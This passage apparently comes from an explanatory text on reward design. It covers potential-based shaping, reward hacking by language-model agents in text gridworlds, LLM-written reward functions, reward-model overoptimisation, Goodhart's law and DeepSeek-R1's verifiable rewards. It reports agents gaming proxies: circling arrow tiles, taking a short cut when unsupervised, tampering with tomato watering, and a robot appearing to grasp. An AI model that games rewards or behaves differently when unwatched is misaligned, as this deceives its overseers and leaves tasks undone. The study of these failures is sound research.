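The best policy is now never to arrive. The direct ride would still have been best with a bonus below about 2.88, but the designer would have had to notice the loop to calculate that limit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that is safe at any size. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close it is to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

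γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a ride through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up, with the usual discounting, to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and every other term in between, and after n steps only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. If the ride has ended, the last term is 0, provided a finished ride has a potential of 0. If the ride goes on forever, the last term shrinks towards 0. The total reward of every ride from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best.

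In the square, let the potential be 4 at A, 8 at B and D, 12 at C, and 0 once the ride is over. The step from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and the step from B to C earns an extra 2.8. The step from C to D subtracts 4.8, and the step from D to A subtracts 4.4. Leaving C for the goal subtracts 12, but the reward of 10 brings the total to −2, which is still better than continuing round the square.

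| Reward | Direct ride | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 8.10 | 0 |
| Arrival, plus 4 for each step nearer | 18.94 | 22.10 |
| Arrival, plus the potential-based reward | 4.10 | −4.00 |

Both returns in the last row are lower than those in the first by exactly 4, the potential of A. Without the γ in the formula, the extra reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and each lap would still yield a net gain of 1.44, because the gains come before the losses and so are discounted less.

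Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy. In the square, that is 8.10 at A, 9 at B, 10 at C and 7.29 at D. Each step of the direct ride then earns a total reward of 0, while the wrong turn from C to D immediately earns −3.44, which makes credit assignment easy. A designer who already knew these values would hardly need to train an agent, but an estimate can help. In one of the experiments Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where its moves go as intended about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total penalty for the remaining steps.

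Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, except rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. The safe limit of 2.88 in the square depends on such knowledge.

### When the base reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even when that ranking is bad. DeepMind (2020) treats CoastRunners as a failure of shaping, in which the extra rewards for hitting targets were not potential-based. OpenAI's account suggests that the problem lay in the base reward itself, because the game gave points for targets and did not directly reward progress around the course. If the designer had added a potential-based bonus for progress to those points, staying in the lagoon would still have outscored finishing the race by the same margin. The designer would have to replace the points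 with a reward for finishing, and could then safely add a potential-based bonus computed from the distance left to race.

OpenAI suggested relying less on hand-written rewards. An agent could imitate human players, learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, or train on many similar games and infer what such games usually reward. The researchers saw that the last idea could also fail, because an agent trained on racing games where the penalty for leaving the road is small might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were higher.

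### Language models in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on problems of this sort. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test environments from 2017, into text. A model sees a grid of characters in which it is the letter A, and chooses to move up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. Five of the environments have both an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden score for what the designers actually want:

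- Boat Race resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns rewards for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps.
- Absent Supervisor has a short cut that costs the agent observed reward only while a supervisor is present. The hidden score always counts it as a violation.
- Tomato Watering lets the agent use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. This is a form of reward tampering.
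- Sokoban has a box that the agent can push into a place from which it can't be moved again. Only the hidden score counts the damage.
- Safe Interruptibility has a tile where the agent may be shut down, and the designers want it not to avoid or disable the shutdown.

Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without extra training, over 100 attempts per environment. They report average scores, not the share of attempts that failed. The table gives the observed average, then the hidden one.

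| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

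The observed average was higher than the hidden one in 11 of the 20 cases, but the averages can mislead in both directions. In one Boat Race attempt, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got its high hidden score in Safe Interruptibility by accident, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

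It is also unclear how much of this is reward hacking. The prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards, so the models had to guess what the grid was for. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, more than halfway to the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached with no instructions. They stress that the remaining gap is large, but the gain from one sentence of instruction suggests that many of the low scores came from models not knowing the task.

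Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no such gap between observed reward and hidden score. In Boat Race, the models learned to go back and forth over one arrow tile. For the two largest models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although those runs stopped before training had fully settled.

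Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' failure to explore. The models are competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, and training strengthens that behaviour before they have tried anything better. The researchers tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, finer credit assignment and a bonus for randomness, but none fixed the problem.

More exploration might not have helped much in these two environments, because training on the observed rewards would favour the intended behaviour only slightly or not at all, even if a model had tried every route. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and received an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 for going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the short cut earns more observed reward than the intended route when the supervisor is absent.

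Exploration better explains the results in Island Navigation, where the observed reward matches the designers' goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering the water ends the attempt. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because ending the attempt quickly lost less reward than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but its other runs did not reach it reliably.

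### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write them as code for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of Claude's functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

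With no added rewards, agents solved this puzzle in 2.3% of attempts. Claude's first attempts at a reward function raised the average to 58.3%, but results varied widely from one function to the next. Wang and colleagues then added up to three rounds of revision. In each round, a program checked a short training run for warning signs, such as a high reward with a low success rate, and Claude rewrote the function. The success rate rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% for a reward function written by people.

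Much of the gain seems to have come from a list of common mistakes in the revision prompt. The success rate was 87.6% when Claude got the list and the raw results but no diagnosis, and 68.6% when it got only the results. In a stricter test, Claude and two other models got the list before their first try, and revision then gave no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons. The program's warnings could also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 and reported reward hacking every time. Claude responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

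These checks depend on a trustworthy measure of success, but Lee and colleagues' measure was itself a proxy. They gave a simulated humanoid robot four tasks, one of which was to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. They used Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes several reward functions, an agent is trained on each, and the model revises the best one using numerical results. The robot trained with Eureka threw the package at the target, which counted as success.

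Their own system, RDA, also has a model watch videos of the robot and judge each part of the task. RDA's robot soon delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning its torso on the package. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing without both hands earned none of that reward.

Across the four tasks, human-written rewards led to success 8% of the time, compared with 42% for RDA's rewards and slightly more for Eureka's. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 watch videos and rate how closely the robot followed its instructions. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average ratings were 0.25 for human-written rewards, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for RDA. But RDA had also used a model's ratings of videos to choose its reward functions, so some of its lead may come from selecting behaviour that such models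 rate highly.

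## A reward learned from human preferences and optimised too far

After the CoastRunners failure, OpenAI suggested that agents could learn from people's judgements of their behaviour. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks such as summarising an article, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. It became a standard part of training chatbots. Asking people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers first train a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's judgements, and use its predictions as rewards.

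### From comparisons to a reward

The process has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. People read each pair and mark the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, to give the preferred answers higher scores.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

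The third step needs a link between scores and choices. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

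Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) = 0.73. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a wrong prediction leads to a larger correction. If three people in four prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

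### How far the model has moved

The reward model learned from the original language model's answers, so its scores become less trustworthy as training changes the language model. Developers therefore keep track of how far the model has moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y and the logarithm is the natural one. If a model at first gives two answers equally often and after training gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. It is 0 if nothing has changed. A model that always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand times has a divergence of log 1000 = 6.9.

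Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where β sets the penalty's weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common implementation, which applies the score at the end of the answer and spreads the penalty over its tokens, the pieces of text the model writes one at a time. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the starting model gave it 0.3, the penalty for that token is β × log 2 = 0.69β.

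In the ideal result of this training, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring answer ends up with a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1. At the lower β, even a small error in the scores could therefore decide almost every answer.

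### A model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines when more training against a reward model stops helping. Asking people to judge the enormous number of answers this requires would be expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead, and counted whichever answer it scored higher as the better one. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

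They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

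With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and on this one the gold score had recovered to 0.55 by 30,000 answers, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores were

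- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

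Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β with height α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> with height βd. The table uses invented constants.

| | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
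| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |

In this example, best-of-n does best with about 147 answers per prompt. Keeping the best of 22,000 would lower the gold score to 0.60.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in the real experiments, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Much of the change in a model during reinforcement learning may affect neither score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Still, the formula has worked outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

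### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same regardless of the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.55 and move it from a KL of 20 to 106.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. A larger language model, with 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion, started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

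Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning. By their account, the greatest possible gain in gold score grows roughly as

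√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the model may use up. The reasoning treats training as picking the best item from a random sample. The best of k draws from a bell curve beats the average by about √(2 log k) standard deviations, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by 41%. It also doubles the KL a developer can usefully spend.

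For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve that grows with √M. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root in the predicted curve. For the larger proxies, the predicted curve fitted better than the plain logarithm, and the difference was statistically significant. With added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the predicted curve still accounted for about 95% of the variation.

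Both studies use a gold model in place of people, which leaves out the errors people make when they prefer an answer because it looks right. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand on human judgements, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold score can't detect this kind of mistake, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

### Goodhart's law

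The falling gold score is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms behind it.

One is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, both follow bell curves centred on 0, and they vary equally. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of only 1, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. In general, the share of the proxy score that is real is

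Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

This explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain why the gold score would fall, because half of every further gain in the proxy score would still be real.

The quality of answers falls only if its relationship to the reward model's score changes as the answers change. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better among the pairs people compared. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those pairs, with the extra length being padding. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this mechanism. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

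### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

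In other words, switching from π′ to π looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. This proxy treats some unequal plans as equal, but it never reverses a ranking.

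That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every day has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all the policies as equal. This is because a policy's value is the sum, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation times the reward for doing so. Unless two such sums rise in the same direction or one is constant, some small change in behaviour increases one and decreases the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best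 possible on the proxy doesn't help, since that set still leaves room for such changes.

A finite set of policies, however, may not include the harmful small change, and Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, which is that the policies must differ in more than one respect. It also extends the main theorem from rewards to learned models of an agent's surroundings, such as the delivery robot's map. With a large set of policies, almost any error in the map makes some worse policy look better, and even a finite set offers no general guarantee.

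The theorem shows only that a misleading pair of policies exists, and training may never find it. The definition of hackability also ignores how much is lost, and it includes harmless cases. A dishwashing agent's proxy reward might count as hackable only because some policy with a terrible dishwashing score would solve climate change, and training on dishwashing would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues left open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation. Gao and colleagues' proxies were all imperfect, but moderate optimisation against them still raised the gold score.

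### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is one way to limit optimisation, but whether it can work depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. They proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no more useful than that model.

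Suppose the starting model very occasionally writes a worthless answer that the proxy scores at t. Training raises the frequency of such answers to 10/t and changes nothing else, which adds about 10 to the average proxy score. The table compares the resulting KL when the original chance of a score above t is 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it is e<sup>−t</sup> (a light tail).

| Score of the worthless answer | Frequency after training | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
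|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the same gain incurs a smaller penalty as the error gets more extreme, so no penalty of this form can prevent that gain. The penalty stays near 10 when the tail is light.

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of answers would have required a KL of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Capping the reward would also rule out this failure.

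Light tails alone don't guarantee safety, though. The proof by Kwa and colleagues also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and they doubt this holds in practice. A reward model that overrates padding violates this condition, since padding both makes answers worse and raises the error.

### Penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty gave no benefit over early stopping. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL, and a stronger penalty only made the model settle sooner. The researchers caution that this may depend on the training settings. Penalties also slow learning, and Ackermann and colleagues note that developers of some recent models have dropped them when rewards are computed by fixed rules. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)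 makes the more basic objection that a penalty narrows the search, but the search still maximises the wrong reward.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation instead. They argue that hacks often occur at narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer has a large effect on the score. Their method penalises how steeply the reward changes with the model's weights, which steers training towards flatter regions. They report that it beat a KL penalty in several settings, including RLHF with GPT as the judge. Their argument doesn't cover flat regions where the proxy reward is wrong.

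Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave this method a harder test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems containing a planted loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. The reward was not learned, but the problem is the same. All runs used a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001). They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

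| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the problems | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| With gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| With trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. For the third method, their own, Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean examples and noted the five main directions in which each set of weights moved. They then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. The method needs clean examples. The experiment covers only one model and one loophole, and its first row is a weak test of KL penalties in general, since a larger β might have held the model back for longer.

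Stopping the plain run at its peak would have given 0.505, close to the table's best peak of 0.530. But the training reward was still rising at that point, so only an independent measurement could have shown when to stop. With a learned reward, that means asking people for new judgements.

New judgements can also repair the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divide training into k equal stages and collect fresh comparisons before each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the earlier example, four stages would add 1.24 to a score of 0.90 at the same total distance. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances of the stages can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

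### Several reward models and the worst case

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If eight out of ten models give a suspicious answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, that answer would be trusted less than an ordinary one that all ten score at 1.2.

| How the scores are combined | Suspicious answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
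| Average | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Averaging still favours the suspicious answer, and the two cautious rules favour the ordinary one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula,

−β log(average of e<sup>−r/β</sup>).

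A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. With β = 1, the suspicious answer gets 0.43. The paper is purely theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which cautious rules reduced reward hacking. It also notes that a variance estimated from only five models has a typical error of about 71%.

The larger problem is that the models may all make the same mistake. If every reward model has learned from the same people that long answers are good, they will all give padded answers high scores, and no rule in the table will lower those scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that training models from different random starting points, or using different models, does not guarantee that they make different errors on the answers that optimisation finds.

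Robust optimisation prepares for errors that no available reward model reveals. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the behaviour of a starting policy. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. With both rewards scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, the true improvement is at least

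ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and P = 1. If χ² = 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the agent has to change its behaviour more to earn the same proxy reward, so that χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, and the new policy may be worse than the old one.

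In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises χ² but optimises a single fixed proxy. The bound depends on knowing ρ, which a designer can estimate only from cases where the true reward is known. The bound also applies only to actions that the starting policy sometimes takes. If a boat has never entered the lagoon, the correlation measured on the race course gives no information about what points in the lagoon are worth.

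## DeepSeek-R1: learning from answers that can be checked

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answers. Many math competition problems have a single number as their solution, so a few lines of code can compare a language model's final answer with the answer key. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward.

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company described the model that January in a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues published a later account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

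### A reward from rules

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3 Base, a general model without special training in reasoning. Developers often show such a model worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The prompt asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, and the reward had two equally weighted parts:

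- The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. In mathematics, a program compared it with the known solution. In programming, it ran the model's code on a set of tests.
- The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

Guo and colleagues decided against a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power. In an example from an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while the language model got worse at problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, much as the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

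Relying on answers that could be checked limited what the model could practise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Its science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess could earn the accuracy reward up to a quarter of the time. Some coding agents also learn to pass software tests without doing the task.

### How GRPO turns scores into changes

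DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers. For R1-Zero, the group had 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
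4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

For answer i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

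| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, and so does a rare mistake. But if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, unless the format rewards differ. Either way, the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem.

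Very hard questions are therefore nearly useless for training. If the model solves a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only 15% of the time. If it solves the question in 0.1% of its attempts, that falls to 1.6%.

GRPO uses the group's mean to estimate the question's value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to estimate values, and that network is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO avoids the memory and computation this network needs. However, it assigns credit crudely, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those that are part of a mistake on the way to a correct result.

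DeepSeek tried two finer-grained methods without much success. The first was a reward model that judged each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and the reward model was again open to reward hacking. The second was a tree search inspired by AlphaZero. A text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess, and the researchers had trouble training a value network fine-grained enough to guide the search.

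GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. It uses a KL penalty, which DeepSeek weighted at only 0.001, to keep the model close to a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained only recent changes. GRPO also uses clipping, so that a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls below 1 − ε times that value.

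### How R1-Zero developed

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, and on MATH, a collection of problems at five levels of difficulty.

| Test | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, January 2025 report | 15.6% | 71.0% |
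| AIME 2024, *Nature* version | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | about 78% | about 95% |
| MATH, level 5 (hardest) | about 55% | about 90% |

Accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed there. In the January report, taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question raised the score from 71.0% to 86.7%. Newer models have since passed these 2025 results. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a ten-word sequence with the test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrased questions may remain, especially from tests published before 2024.

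The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. In the longer answers, the model often went back over earlier steps or tried another approach. DeepSeek counted the uses of ten words that tend to accompany such checking, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The answers had also grown much longer, so checking may not have taken up a larger share of them. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one answer from partway through training, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

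The reward evidently favoured long reasoning, but Guo and colleagues set the limit on its length. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The spikes in the use of "wait" came at about the same time. This complicates their claim that the longer answers came entirely from the model's own adaptation.

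The reward also didn't measure readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. After this step, R1 scored 71.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6, but only 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Further training raised R1's instruction-following score to 83.3 and its AIME score to 79.8%. This training included a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward model only for the last 400 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

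The conversational tone of R1's reasoning comes largely from the examples, which DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite in the first person. DeepSeek warns that this tone may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

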